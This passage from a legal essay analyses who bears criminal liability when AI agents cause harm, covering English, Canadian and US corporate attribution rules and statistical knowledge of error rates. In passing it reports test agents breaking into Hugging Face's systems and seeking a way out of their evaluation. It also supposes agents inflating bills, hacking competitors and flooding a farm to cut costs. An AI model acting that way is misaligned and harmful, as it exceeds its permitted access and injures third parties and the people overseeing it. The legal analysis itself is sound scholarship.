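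To prove negligence, the prosecution compares the defendant with a competent person who would have set tighter limits in the instruction, tested the agent properly and kept up with reports about similar systems. Giannini and Kwik think AI makes even this standard hard to apply. They use the term "negligence failures" for cases in which risk-taking, foreseeability and awareness do not make any human liable. Much depends on whether the defendant should have foreseen the particular harm or only some harm. If any foreseeable harm were enough, every driver would risk conviction, because driving is never entirely safe.

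English law also limits how far a prosecutor can rely on what a test would have shown if nobody ran it. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist failed to examine the back of a boy's eyes properly and missed signs of the condition that later killed him. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction for gross negligence manslaughter because the risk of death had to be foreseeable from what she knew at the time, not from what a proper examination would have revealed. If an AI agent in a clinic caused a death, managers who had skipped its safety tests could rely on the same reasoning. A fraud charge over the hospital's bills would require more than negligence in any case.

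### Fifty false bills

Suppose now that the hospital has tested its agent thoroughly, and the finance director knows that it inflates one bill in 200 and that the hospital is about to send 10,000 bills. If the agent prepares each bill in a separate run, and an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in another, the chance that none of *n* bills is inflated is (199/200)ⁿ.

| Bills sent | Expected number of inflated bills | Chance of at least one |
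|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 10,000 | 50 | Practically certain |

In the last row, the chance that every bill is accurate is about 1.7 in 10²², and the number of inflated bills will most likely be between 36 and 64. The director can therefore be practically certain that some bills will be false, even though the odds are 199 to 1 that any particular bill is accurate.

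The calculation depends on the runs being independent, and copies of the same software may not be. "One in 200" could instead mean a one-in-200 chance of a hidden flaw that would inflate every bill. The expected number of inflated bills would still be 50, but there would be a 99.5% chance of none. A prosecutor who relies on statistics therefore has to prove what the figure meant and that the director understood it.

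Whether the director in the table *knows* that the hospital will send false bills depends on how one describes the conduct. If the conduct is sending a particular bill, the director is aware of only a small risk that the bill is false. If the conduct is running the agent 10,000 times, at least one false bill is practically certain, so the director appears to satisfy the Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge.

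The US legal scholar Kenneth Simons argued in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012) that statistical knowledge that somebody will be harmed is normally less culpable than knowing that one act will harm one person. A company that starts a large enough construction project can be almost certain that somebody will be badly hurt, but few people would say that it knowingly injures its workers in the way an attacker does. If the two were equally culpable, a company could turn an acceptable risk into a knowing wrong just by doing more of the same work. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* would similarly confine the substantial-certainty test in civil law to cases where the defendant knows that the harm will fall on a particular victim, or on someone in a small class of potential victims within a localised area.

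This helps the hospital's director less than it would help a builder. All 50 false bills go to the government health programme, a single victim whose identity the director knows. The builder also has a good reason to accept some danger, because the project cannot go ahead without it. The director could say the same of automated billing only if it was impractical to catch the false bills before they went out.

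Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan would avoid the question. According to Simons in *Retributivism Refined*, they would replace every other fault element with recklessness. Under their theory, people should act only when the interests they are pursuing outweigh the risks to others, as they themselves estimate those risks. The director's fault would then depend on whether the agent's benefits justified the 50 bills, not on whether the director "knows" about them. This approach is attractive for AI agents because it focuses on the reasons for using the agent and the available precautions. But it is a proposal for reform, and a court applying a statute containing the word "knowingly" still has to decide what the director knew.

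The better view is that the error rate alone does not prove that the director knew a particular bill was false or intended to send it. If the prosecution charges the whole batch as one scheme, a jury applying *Woollin* could find that the director intended some overpayment, though it would not have to. It should hesitate to do so if the director was trying to reduce the error rate, and be readier to if the director kept the money when he or she could easily have identified the false bills afterwards.

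The wider test of knowledge in English fraud law makes a conviction easier to obtain. Somebody who has read the test report arguably knows that any of the 10,000 bills might be untrue. But anyone who employs fallible clerks knows the same about their bills, so on that reading a conviction would depend almost entirely on whether the director was dishonest.

Recklessness fits most naturally, but it requires an unreasonable risk. If the hospital's human coders used to inflate 2% of bills, the agent has cut the expected number of inflated bills from 200 to 50. Switching to the agent was hardly reckless, though ignoring a cheap way to catch the remaining 50 might be.

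### Whose mind, and when

In the example so far, the finance director has set the goal, read the tests and received the warnings. In practice, people in different companies may do these things. A designer knows how the agent tends to behave but may never hear of the hospital. The person who sets the goal knows how much pressure there is to meet it, and a supervisor sees the bills. To convict any one of them of fraud, a prosecutor must prove that this person had the whole fault element.

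In *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) had to decide whose state of mind to examine. B2C2 used its own software to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. The software's programmer, Mr Boonen, had set it to offer ether at about 10 bitcoin each whenever the exchange's list of open orders was nearly empty. In April 2017, failures in Quoine's systems emptied the list and triggered automatic purchases of ether for other traders at the best price available, which was B2C2's offer at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

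Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because B2C2 knew, or should have known, that the buyers were making a mistake. But B2C2's software made the contracts without any human at the company being aware of them. The majority held that a court should look at what the programmer knew, from the time of programming until the software made the contract. The programmer, Mr Boonen, did not have to foresee the details of the mistake. It would have been enough if he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept his price, and had been acting to exploit that. The argument failed because he had set the price mainly to protect B2C2 and thought it unlikely that anyone would pay it. According to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020), the four judges in the majority included the Chief Justice of Singapore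 and a former Chief Justice of Australia.

Judge Jonathan Mance dissented, writing that "computers are outworkers, not overlords". He thought the majority's approach required Mr Boonen either to have predicted the events of that night or to have believed that every trade at his price must be a mistake. Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have thought. He considered the answer obvious, because when Mr Boonen saw the trades the next morning, he e-mailed Quoine about a "major" database breakdown.

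Criminal courts can learn from the case, but they cannot simply adopt it, because the judges were deciding who should bear a loss, not whether to punish anybody. Some of the rules they considered were satisfied by what a party should have known, and even actual knowledge needed only to be probable, whereas a criminal court must be sure. Mance's test would be especially dangerous in a criminal trial. He pointed out that criminal law also judges dishonesty by an objective standard, but it applies that standard to what the defendant actually knew or believed. His test would add facts that nobody at B2C2 knew at the time, so a court applying it could convict people for what they would have thought if they had been watching.

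B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so it made sense to ask why the programmer had chosen that output. The trial judge expressly left open the case of an AI system that might have "a mind of its own". The designer of a general-purpose agent has not chosen its billing codes in a similar way, so the person who set its goal and the supervisor will often be more relevant than the designer.

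The majority's time frame is more useful because it covers somebody who learns of a problem after the programming and lets the software keep running to take advantage of it. Criminal law has a similar rule. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep holding a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had started the fire and did nothing when he noticed it. A supervisor who launched the billing agent and later finds false bills is in a similar position. A supervisor who took over after the launch did not create the danger, so a prosecutor would have to find another source for a duty to act, perhaps the supervisor's contract.

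### What earlier incidents prove

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks AI companies are running out of excuses. Kajunju told Johnson that only the first company whose agents hacked somebody could say it had not known they might. After several incidents, Kajunju argued, letting it happen again is "at a minimum knowing". Peterson and Nolette also expected the law to change, as jurors became more familiar with AI agents and formed firmer views about how people should use them. They wrote in June 2025, before the Hugging Face break-in, when their examples were still hypothetical.

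Kajunju is right that ignorance has become harder to plead, but "knowing" is too strong a word. Several published incidents show that AI agents can break into other people's systems, but not how often they do, because nobody has published the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. Someone who has read about these incidents is aware of a risk, which is what recklessness requires, but is far from the practical certainty in the last row of the table.

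Publication of an incident also doesn't prove that a defendant knew about it. The head of security at an AI company would struggle to persuade a jury that they had missed the Hugging Face incident, but a hospital's finance director might well have missed it. This matters less for negligence, because the court can ask what a competent person in the same job would have read. The incident also has to resemble the act. A break-in during a hacking test is some evidence of what an agent might do in other hacking tests, but very little evidence of what it might do with billing codes. The most useful incident for a prosecutor is one involving the same agent doing similar work at the same company.

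Even then, a jury could treat the repairs that OpenAI's staff made before resuming testing as reasonable care, or as proof that the staff knew the agents would look for a way out. The choice would depend largely on whether the people who restarted the test believed the repairs were enough, and on what their engineers had told them.

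## Testing the directing-mind and senior-manager rules

Suppose the hospital with the billing agent is in England, and investigators find the finance director's instruction to "find another way" if honest coding does not bring in enough money. A jury could convict the director of fraud. Whether it could also convict the hospital depends on the director's position there. The directing-mind test requires the director to embody the hospital's directing mind and will for the work in question, while the senior-manager rule requires only a significant role in running a substantial part of the hospital.

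### The directing-mind test

The directing-mind test began with a civil claim over a cargo of benzine. The steamship *Edward Dawson* sailed with defective boilers, ran aground and caught fire, and the cargo's owner sued the shipowner, Lennard's Carrying Co. A statute protected shipowners against claims for fire damage that happened without their "actual fault or privity". The company denied fault but produced no evidence that Mr Lennard, the director who managed the ship, had been unaware of the state of the boilers. In 1915 the House of Lords treated his fault as the company's own. Viscount Haldane reasoned that a company is an abstraction with no mind or body, so a court has to find the person who is "the very ego and centre of the personality of the corporation" (quoted in vLex's *Corporate Crime And The Senior Manager Test*). By 1944 the criminal courts had accepted that a company could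 be guilty of conspiracy on a similar basis.

The leading case on who counts as a company's directing mind is the House of Lords' *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971). In September 1969 a poster in the window of a Tesco store in Northwich offered Radiant washing powder at 2s. 11d., a shilling off the usual price. The discounted packets had sold out, and an assistant had filled the shelf with ordinary ones without telling the store manager, Mr Clement. A pensioner had to pay 3s. 11d. and complained. Clement had not checked the shelf that morning, although he had written "All special offers O.K." in the store's record book.

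Tesco was guilty of an offence unless it could prove that "another person" was to blame and that it had taken all reasonable precautions. The magistrates convicted it because they thought a company's own store manager could not be "another person". The House of Lords disagreed and quashed the conviction. Clement, the store manager, had about sixty staff, but Tesco had hundreds of stores, and he reported to the board through a branch inspector, an area controller and a regional director. The Lords did not treat his mistakes as the company's because he took orders from these superiors.

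Lord Reid thought that the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers normally act as the company. He added that a board could delegate to somebody else with "full discretion to act independently of instructions", and that this person could then act as the company within the limits of the delegation.

The offence in *Tesco* required no guilty mind, and the judges were interpreting a defence in a consumer protection statute. Courts nevertheless came to use the judges' reasoning to decide whose knowledge and intention count as a company's in fraud and other serious crimes.

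### What Meridian changed

Two senior employees of Meridian Global Funds Management, an investment company, used its money to build a secret stake in a New Zealand business. New Zealand law required a shareholder to give notice once it knew its stake had passed a certain size. The two employees knew Meridian's stake had passed that size and deliberately gave no notice. Meridian argued that it had not known, because neither employee was on its board and the board knew nothing about the shares.

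The Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court of appeal, rejected that argument in 1995. Lord Hoffmann started from the statute instead of the company's hierarchy. If lawmakers meant a rule to apply to companies, a court had to work out whose act, knowledge or state of mind they meant to count as the company's. Here, it was that of the people with authority to buy the shares. Otherwise "the policy of the Act would be defeated", because a company could escape the duty for as long as its board paid no attention. On this approach, the same employee could count as the company for a disclosure duty but not for fraud.

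English criminal courts confined *Meridian* to offences whose wording or purpose calls for a rule other than the *Tesco* test. After the Southall rail crash killed seven people, the Court of Appeal refused to hold a company liable for manslaughter unless a guilty individual could be identified with it. In *R v St Regis Paper Co* (2011), a technical manager at a paper mill had deliberately made false entries in its pollution records. Although the company had put him in charge of those environmental duties, the court would not treat his intention as the company's.

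For a company that uses AI agents, *Meridian* matters most when a regulatory statute requires the company to disclose something it knows. A court might decide that the knowledge of the employee who runs the agents is enough, even if the board did not know about the problem. But the two employees at Meridian knew exactly what they had bought, so the decision does not establish that information in a computer system counts as knowledge.

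### Why the case against Barclays failed

In 2008 Barclays needed new capital and wanted to avoid a government bailout. It raised £4.4 billion in June and £6.8 billion in November, partly from investors in Qatar. Investors in the same class expected to receive equal commission, which was 1.5% according to the published documents for June. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes complex economic crime, alleged that the Qatari investors had insisted on 3.25%. It alleged that Barclays had disguised the difference as a £42 million fee for advisory services, and had used a second agreement, for £280 million, for the same purpose in November. According to the SFO, those involved included the chief executive, John Varley, and the finance director, Christopher Lucas.

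A Crown Court judge dismissed the charges against the bank in May 2018. The SFO asked for permission to bring them again, but the High Court refused in *The Serious Fraud Office v Barclays Plc & Anor* (2018). Lord Justice Davis assumed that the SFO could prove everything it alleged, including the executives' dishonesty, but held that their dishonesty could not be attributed to the bank. A directing mind must have full discretion over the function concerned, and the executives did not, because the board had reserved the capital raisings to itself and a finance committee with a majority of non-executive directors.

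The executives could negotiate with the investors and bind the bank to individual transactions of up to £150 million. But Chambers and Partners' *Corporate criminal liability and the Barclays judgements* explains that only the board and its committees could commit Barclays to raising the capital or paying a secret commission. On 28 October the finance committee authorised Varley and the chairman to finalise the second capital raising jointly, but the chairman was not involved in the second advisory agreement. Nobody who allegedly knew about the fraud therefore had the authority to commit the bank to the deal.

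Davis accepted that a company can be guilty of a crime it never authorised. Otherwise hardly any company could commit fraud, because boards do not normally approve sham contracts. He distinguished authority to commit the crime from authority to complete the capital raisings without the board, which the executives lacked. The distinction is coherent, but it is a strange description of how a bank works, given that Varley had signed the first advisory agreement and sat on both the board and its finance committee.

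None of this means there was a fraud. The individuals denied dishonesty, and a jury acquitted the last three of them in February 2020. Fountain Court Chambers reported that month that the courts had lifted the restrictions on publishing the two Barclays judgments.

### Large companies and small ones

Critics of the directing-mind test usually object that it makes a large company harder to convict than a small one. The owner of a ten-person firm probably gave the order and read the e-mails, whereas the people in a bank who know what happened are often several levels below those with full discretion.

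Two manslaughter cases illustrate the contrast between large and small companies. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. *The Corporate Agent in Criminal Law* (2020), drawing on the official inquiry, notes that similar failings had nearly caused a disaster at least five times before. The trial of the ferry's operator, P&O European Ferries, collapsed because the prosecution could not prove manslaughter against anyone senior enough. A few years later, four teenagers died on a canoeing trip run by OLL Ltd, a small activity company. Its managing director had ignored a written safety warning, and a jury convicted both him and the company.

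Politicians and prosecutors have complained about the test for decades. Six weeks after the *Tesco* decision, one MP objected that nobody had expected a large company "to escape simply by blaming one of its managers", according to Hansard (1971), the official record of Parliament. The minister replied that the decision had not significantly weakened the law. Bott and Lennon report in *Protecting Directors or Protecting Companies* that Lisa Osofsky, then the SFO's director, told MPs much later that the test had left her agency "hamstrung".

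Davis saw some force in the criticism, but he defended the test because it gives companies and courts a degree of certainty and reflects criminal law's concern with culpability. In civil law, an employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong without being at fault itself, because the purpose is to compensate the victim. But a conviction for fraud is an accusation of dishonesty, and on this view a court should not make that accusation against a company merely because it employed a dishonest person.

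This is a good reason for requiring the company itself to be guilty, but the *Tesco* test is a poor way to find out whether it is. The result in *Barclays* depended on committee resolutions, which are weak evidence of whether the bank was dishonest. The test also makes it harder to convict a company whose board keeps formal control of important decisions, however little the board finds out.

*The Corporate Agent in Criminal Law* proposes a much wider rule than the one UK lawmakers adopted. Every officer and employee would count as the company itself when acting within their actual or apparent authority, so the person who runs an AI agent could make the company guilty without holding a senior post.

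### The senior-manager rule

Section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 introduced the senior-manager rule for listed economic crimes, including fraud, bribery and false accounting. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 replaced it with a rule that covers every offence. Section 250 applies only from its commencement, so a prosecutor must first establish the date of the conduct.

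| Date of the conduct | Listed economic crimes | Other offences |
|---|---|---|
| Before 26 December 2023 | Directing-mind test | Directing-mind test |
| 26 December 2023 to 28 June 2026 | Directing-mind test or section 196 | Directing-mind test |
| From 29 June 2026 | Directing-mind test or section 250 | Directing-mind test or section 250 |

The directing-mind test appears throughout the table because the new senior-manager rule supplements it. UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) confirm that the legislation neither replaces nor amends the common law.

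Under section 250, if a senior manager commits an offence in the course of exercising actual or apparent authority, the organisation also commits that offence. The manager must have committed the offence but need not have been convicted of it, so the prosecution could prove the manager's guilt at the company's trial even if it never charged the manager. Reed Smith (2026) stresses that this includes proving any intention, knowledge or recklessness that the offence requires.

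A senior manager is an individual who plays a significant role in managing or organising the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in making decisions about how to do so. Osborne Clarke's summary is too broad because it includes anyone with influence over decisions. A regional sales clerk may influence a decision without having a significant role in making it, and the decision may not concern a substantial part of the business.

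Whether someone is a senior manager depends more on what they do than on their job title. According to the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 Explanatory Notes* (2023), which discuss the same definition, a senior manager need not be a director or even an employee. The definition normally covers a finance or operations chief, and it can cover people in strategic or compliance roles. Whether a part of the business is substantial depends on how important it is to the whole. Slaughter and May suggest that regional managers and senior project managers could also qualify, depending on how the organisation works.

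In *Tesco*, Clement would probably still not count as a senior manager, because one store was a tiny part of a national business. The regional director would be more likely to qualify. In *Barclays*, the chief executive and the finance director would plainly qualify. Section 250 would therefore have removed the obstacle that ended the case against the bank, but the prosecution would still have had to prove that one of them had committed fraud.

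### Authority without permission to commit a crime

Actual authority is the authority the company has given the manager, expressly or by implication. In civil law, apparent authority is the authority the company leads outsiders to believe the manager has. For example, a company might secretly forbid its sales director to sign contracts above £1 million but continue to present the director to customers as able to sign them.

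A company can be guilty even if the manager had no permission to commit the crime itself. According to the 2023 notes, the act only has to be of a type the manager could undertake, or that someone in that position would ordinarily undertake. In the notes' example, a chief financial officer deliberately makes false statements about the company's finances, and the company is guilty too because making statements about its finances is part of the job.

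This is much easier to satisfy than the test in *Barclays*, but Slaughter and May warn that criminal courts may not adopt the civil meaning of apparent authority, because the reasons for making a company pay compensation differ from the reasons for convicting it. In May 2026 the firm added that prosecutors had not yet brought a case under section 196, more than two years after it came into force. The boundaries of "senior manager" and "apparent authority" therefore remain uncertain.

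When an AI agent commits the act, a court should look at the manager's authority to do what the manager did. For example, a company may tell its head of sales that agents must never contact a certain group of customers, and the head of sales may give an agent access to those customers anyway. Choosing and instructing agents is still the type of work the head of sales does, so the company could not avoid section 250 just by showing that it had banned the message the agent sent.

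### What a careful company cannot plead

A company has no defence under section 250 that it had reasonable procedures to prevent the crime. Hargreaves (2026), in *Section 250*, points out that the company can be liable however good its compliance framework is. Good procedures may still persuade a prosecutor not to bring the case or a judge to impose a lower fine.

The manager also need not have meant to help the company. Slaughter and May give the example of a senior manager who diverts the company's money into a personal account, which could in theory make the company guilty of a fraud against itself. At common law, as the High Court of Justice noted in *Barclays*, judges are slow to attribute a crime to the company that was its victim. Section 250 contains no such exception, though a court might still clear the company by finding that stealing from an employer is outside a manager's authority.

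A company can be guilty only of an offence punishable by a fine, and section 250 does not apply where all the conduct happened outside the United Kingdom, unless the company would have been guilty if it had done those things itself. Slaughter and May note that prosecutors can often settle an economic crime through a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends the case while the company pays a penalty and meets other conditions. Parliament did not extend these agreements to the other offences that section 250 now covers. If a senior manager used agents to hack a competitor, prosecutors might therefore have to take the company to trial or not prosecute it.

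Reed Smith warns that section 250 could make a company guilty of gross negligence manslaughter. But the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 abolished that offence for companies and created a separate one. A court would have to decide whether section 250 has revived the old offence by implication, and judges are usually reluctant to read a statute that way.

### Canada's senior-officer rule

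Canada adopted a related rule more than twenty years earlier. Under section 22.2 of its Criminal Code, a senior officer can make an organisation a party to an offence that requires fault other than negligence. A senior officer is someone who plays an important role in setting the organisation's policies or is responsible for managing an important aspect of its activities. Directors, chief executives and chief financial officers always qualify.

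The definition of "senior officer" can cover people quite far down a company's hierarchy. In *R v Metron Construction* (2013), four workers died when a platform collapsed at a Toronto building site. The company pleaded guilty on the basis that its site supervisor was a senior officer, so the court did not have to decide whether that was correct. The case concerned Canada's separate rule for negligence, but the same definition applies to section 22.2.

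Under section 22.2, the senior officer must intend at least partly to benefit the organisation. The organisation is then a party to the offence in any of three situations:

- The senior officer commits or takes part in the offence while acting within the scope of their authority.
- The senior officer has the required state of mind and, within that authority, directs other representatives to do the criminal act.
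- The senior officer knows that a representative is committing an offence, or is about to, and does not take all reasonable measures to stop it.

Section 250 has no equivalent of the last situation. Suppose a hospital's billing clerk is deliberately sending false bills, and the finance director finds out and does nothing. In Canada, the hospital may be guilty because of the director's inaction. In the United Kingdom, prosecutors would have to prove that the director had committed an offence.

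English prosecutors may be able to treat a manager's silence as encouragement. In *R v JF Alford Transport* (1997), drivers for a haulage firm had falsified their records of driving hours. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of the firm and its managers, but accepted that a manager who knows of such conduct, can stop it and deliberately does not may be guilty of encouraging it. The Canadian rule is still easier to apply, because the prosecutor does not have to prove that the manager's silence amounted to encouragement.

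If an AI agent replaces the clerk, even the Canadian rule is hard to apply. A representative is a director, partner, employee, member, agent or contractor, and "agent" has its ordinary legal meaning. Software is not a representative and cannot be a party to an offence. A finance director who knows that an AI agent is sending false bills therefore has no offender to stop. The director might personally commit fraud by keeping the agent running, and the hospital could then be guilty in either country. If the director only suspects that the agent is unreliable, Canada's extra rule makes no difference.

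### When no human has committed the offence

The directing-mind test attributes a person's state of mind to a company. Viscount Haldane looked for the company's will "in the person of somebody", and an AI agent has no state of mind that criminal law recognises. An agent can still resemble a directing mind, because the board may give it a goal and full freedom to decide how to reach it, and may leave its individual decisions unsupervised. Under Lord Reid's reasoning, a human manager given that much discretion by the board could act as the company.

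An AI agent cannot be a senior manager either. Section 250 defines a senior manager as an "individual", a narrower word than "person", which can include a company. Two sections earlier, the same Act allows ministers to regulate AI services that people could use to commit certain offences. Since Parliament dealt with AI there but did not mention it in section 250, a court would have little reason to read "individual" as including software.

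Widening the group of people whose offences can be attributed to a company helps a prosecutor only if one of the added people is guilty. A company might have a board of eight, forty senior managers and ten thousand other employees. The directing-mind test may require the prosecutor to look for a guilty person among the eight. The senior-manager rule extends the search to the forty. If nobody at the company has committed the offence, extending the search to all ten thousand would not help the prosecutor either.

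The Hugging Face intrusion began around 10 July 2026, less than two weeks after section 250 came into force. CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) mentions unauthorised computer access as an offence that companies may now commit, but its example involves a senior manager who directs or authorises the access. On the published facts, nobody at OpenAI did that, so section 250 would not supply the intention the offence requires, even if an English court had jurisdiction.

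The new rule could change the outcome on different facts. Suppose the head of testing at an AI company watched its agents enter another company's servers, understood that they had no permission, and let them continue in order to see how far they would get. That person might have committed an offence under the Computer Misuse Act. Under the *Tesco* test, the company could argue that its board had never given the head of testing full discretion. Under section 250, the prosecution would need to prove only that testing was a substantial part of the company's activities and that this person had a significant role in managing it.

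### Who is the senior manager of a fleet of agents?

Companies increasingly run many AI agents at once, and some agents assign work to others. The definition of a senior manager in section 250 refers to activities and does not require the person to have any staff. Someone who supervises no people could therefore qualify by running a group of agents that handles all of a company's customer complaints. The table shows how the definition might apply to people involved with such a group.

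| Who | Likely to be a senior manager? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Technology chief who decides what work agents take over | Yes | Decides how to organise a substantial part of the business |
| Head of the department whose work the agents do | Often | Depends on the department's importance to the business |
| Compliance head who sets limits for every agent | Quite possibly | The role can affect the whole business, and the definition can include compliance staff |
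| Outside consultant who runs the agents for a client | Possibly | Employment status does not matter |
| Engineer who writes one agent's instructions | Rarely | Usually carries out other people's decisions |
| AI agent that assigns work to other agents | No | Is not an individual |

A consultancy firm cannot be its client's senior manager, because it is not an individual, but the consultant it sends might be. A company that hands its claims department to an outside consultant and a few hundred AI agents could therefore be guilty through someone it has never employed. The prosecution would still have to show that the consultant played a significant role in managing the claims work, rather than merely maintaining the software.

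Engineers may also have more influence than their position suggests. At OpenAI, on-call staff decided on 27 June that the evaluation did not need to stop. A decision like that can affect thousands of agents, but making one during a shift does not necessarily give someone a significant role in running the business. A person who decides when all such tests may start, how much freedom the agents have and who may stop them is much closer to the definition of a senior manager. That person could well qualify in an AI company, where testing models is central to the business, but the head of a small experiment with AI agents at a supermarket chain probably would not.

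An engineer may occasionally count as a company's directing mind too. In *El Ajou v Dollar Land Holdings* (1994), a civil case, the Court of Appeal treated a chairman with no active role in general management as the company's directing mind for certain payments because he controlled them, even though the board had passed no resolution giving him that power. If a board leaves its AI agents entirely to one engineer who answers to nobody, a prosecutor could argue that the engineer is the company's directing mind for that work. The High Court in *Barclays* thought that *El Ajou* gave the SFO only limited help, so this argument would be difficult unless the board had really given up control.

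When a company replaces middle managers with AI agents, the people who remain each control more of the business, so a larger share of them will meet the definition of a senior manager. But they also see less of what happens in the business, so they are less likely to know enough to commit an offence.

### When the senior manager was reckless

A reckless senior manager can make a company guilty if recklessness is enough for the offence. Suppose a water company's head of operations lets AI agents control its pumps and tells them to cut electricity costs. In simulations, the agents sometimes save power by releasing water onto neighbouring land. Engineers recommend a cheap device that would prevent this, but the head of operations decides against it. The agents later flood a farm and destroy the farmer's machinery.

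The Criminal Damage Act 1971 makes it an offence to damage another person's property recklessly. The head of operations knew of the risk and had no good reason to take it, so a jury could convict that person. The agents' choice to release the water is unlikely to break the chain of causation, because the simulations had shown them doing so. Before 29 June 2026, the company could have argued that its head of operations was not its directing mind. Now, if the head of operations is guilty, the company can be guilty too, because the head of operations is a senior manager. This applies even if the board knew nothing about the simulations and had a policy requiring safety devices.

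Although there is no procedures defence, the company's precautions can still matter. If the head of operations had installed the device and had good reason to believe it would work, taking the remaining risk might have been reasonable. The manager would then have committed no offence, and there would be nothing to attribute to the company. Precautions help in this way only if they affect what the manager knew or did, so a safety policy that the manager ignored would not help.

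The result also depends on who received the warning. If the engineers never told the head of operations about the simulations, that person was not aware of the risk and so was not reckless. The engineers might have been reckless, but that would not make the company guilty under either rule unless one of them was a senior manager or directing mind.

Recklessness is not enough for an offence that requires knowledge or intention, however senior the manager is. Section 250 does not change this, so a finance director's carelessness about a billing agent does not count as dishonesty.

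False statements to investors raise a less obvious problem. The offence under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 can be committed recklessly, but the offender must make the statement. If an AI agent writes to investors from the company's account, the reasoning in *Janus* suggests that the company makes the statement. But section 250 requires the senior manager to commit the whole offence. The finance director's lawyers could argue that only the company made the statement and only the director was reckless, so neither committed the whole offence.

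A prosecutor could reply that the director used the agent to make the statements, much as a person can commit a crime through an innocent human. This argument should succeed if the director chose to use the agent, controlled what it told investors and could have stopped it. The argument would be harder to make if the marketing department ran the agent and the finance director had only read a worrying report about it.

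The older directing-mind test might then be more useful than the new rule in section 250. If the finance director was the company's directing mind for its dealings with investors, a court could attribute the director's recklessness to the company and combine it with the company's own statement. Section 250 covers more people, but its wording gives a court no obvious way to attribute a manager's state of mind alone.

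## Testing respondeat superior

In the United States, the hospital would be guilty of fraud under respondeat superior even if a junior billing clerk had knowingly sent false bills to bring in money for it, so the finance director's seniority would not matter.

Respondeat superior could also make the water company guilty even if its engineers never warned the head of operations that the AI agents might flood a farm. In a US state that applies the rule and makes reckless damage a crime, one engineer's recklessness is enough to make the company guilty.

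### The elements of the rule

A prosecutor must prove that an employee or agent committed a crime, did so within the scope of their work, and intended at least partly to benefit the company.

The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). The railroad's published rate for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was usually 23 cents per 100 pounds. Two of its traffic managers agreed by letter to refund 5 cents for a Detroit dealer, who might otherwise have shipped the sugar by water. The Elkins Act banned such rebates and treated an employee's act within the scope of employment as the railroad's own. The trial court fined the railroad $108,000 and its assistant traffic manager $6,000.

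The railroad argued that Congress had no power to make it criminally liable for its employees' acts, because its board had not authorised any crime and the fine would fall on innocent shareholders. Justice Day replied that companies already had to pay damages for their employees' wrongs, and that criminal liability went "only a step farther". He added that the government had been unable to stop the rebates while the law punished only individuals, because the companies kept the benefit.

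Congress had written the attribution rule into the Elkins Act, so the Court did not have to invent one. Thomas's *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad—Worse, It's Too Narrow* describes how lower courts then applied the rule to statutes without such a clause. By 1943 the Supreme Court regarded an express clause as unnecessary.

The scope of employment covers the employee's general line of work, including acts that outsiders would reasonably assume the employee had authority to perform. The traffic managers had authority to set rates, so the illegal rebates fell within the scope of their employment.

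The intended benefit can be slight. According to Thomas, courts now ask whether the company could have benefited from the conduct, whether or not it did. The requirement can still decide a case. In *Standard Oil Company of Texas v. United States* (1962), a federal appeals court reversed the company's conviction because the employees had been acting for an outsider instead of their employer.

### Disobedient employees and careful companies

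A company can be guilty of an employee's act even if it had forbidden the act, as Judge Browning explained in *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972). The company that appealed was another defendant, Western International Hotels. Businesses in Portland, Oregon, had formed an association to attract conventions and asked hotel suppliers to help fund it with 1% of their sales to member hotels. The hotels agreed to buy less from suppliers that did not pay, which was an illegal boycott under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute.

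The manager of Western's Portland hotel and his assistant testified that they had twice told its purchasing agent to take no part in the boycott. The purchasing agent threatened a supplier anyway, and said he did so because he was angry with the supplier's representative. The court upheld Western's conviction. Judge Browning thought employees under pressure to make profits were unlikely to take a general instruction to obey antitrust law seriously. He said a company had to enforce such instructions "by means commensurate with the obvious risks".

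The hotel manager was also a defendant, and his acquittal did not help the company. Prosecutors can therefore convict an employer without first convicting an employee. But the case still depended on what people had done, including a purchasing agent who had knowingly made a threat.

Browning based his reasoning on the Sherman Act, but courts have taken a similar approach to other crimes. In *United States v. Ionia Management* (2009), a ship's crew had dumped oily waste at sea and hidden it from the authorities. The appeals court refused to make prosecutors prove that the shipping company lacked effective procedures to prevent this. It accepted only that a compliance programme might help a jury decide whether an employee had acted within the scope of the job.

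A compliance programme matters more before trial than during it. The Justice Department tells federal prosecutors to consider how good a company's programme was at the time of the offence and how good it is at the time of the charging decision. A company with strong controls may therefore avoid prosecution even where a jury would have had to convict it. Judges can also reduce a fine if the company had an effective programme.

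The Model Penal Code has a narrower rule, and some states have adopted versions of it. Under section 2.07, a company is guilty of most serious offences only if its board or a "high managerial agent" authorised, requested, commanded, performed or recklessly tolerated the offence. A high managerial agent is someone with enough responsibility that their conduct can fairly be taken to represent company policy. The hospital's finance director would probably qualify, but the billing clerk would not.

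Section 2.07 keeps something close to respondeat superior for minor offences and for statutes that lawmakers plainly meant to apply to companies. Even then, the company normally has a defence if it proves that the responsible manager used due diligence to prevent the offence. Western could have tried to cite the instructions to its purchasing agent as due diligence, though a jury might have thought two warnings were too few.

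### Adding up what employees know

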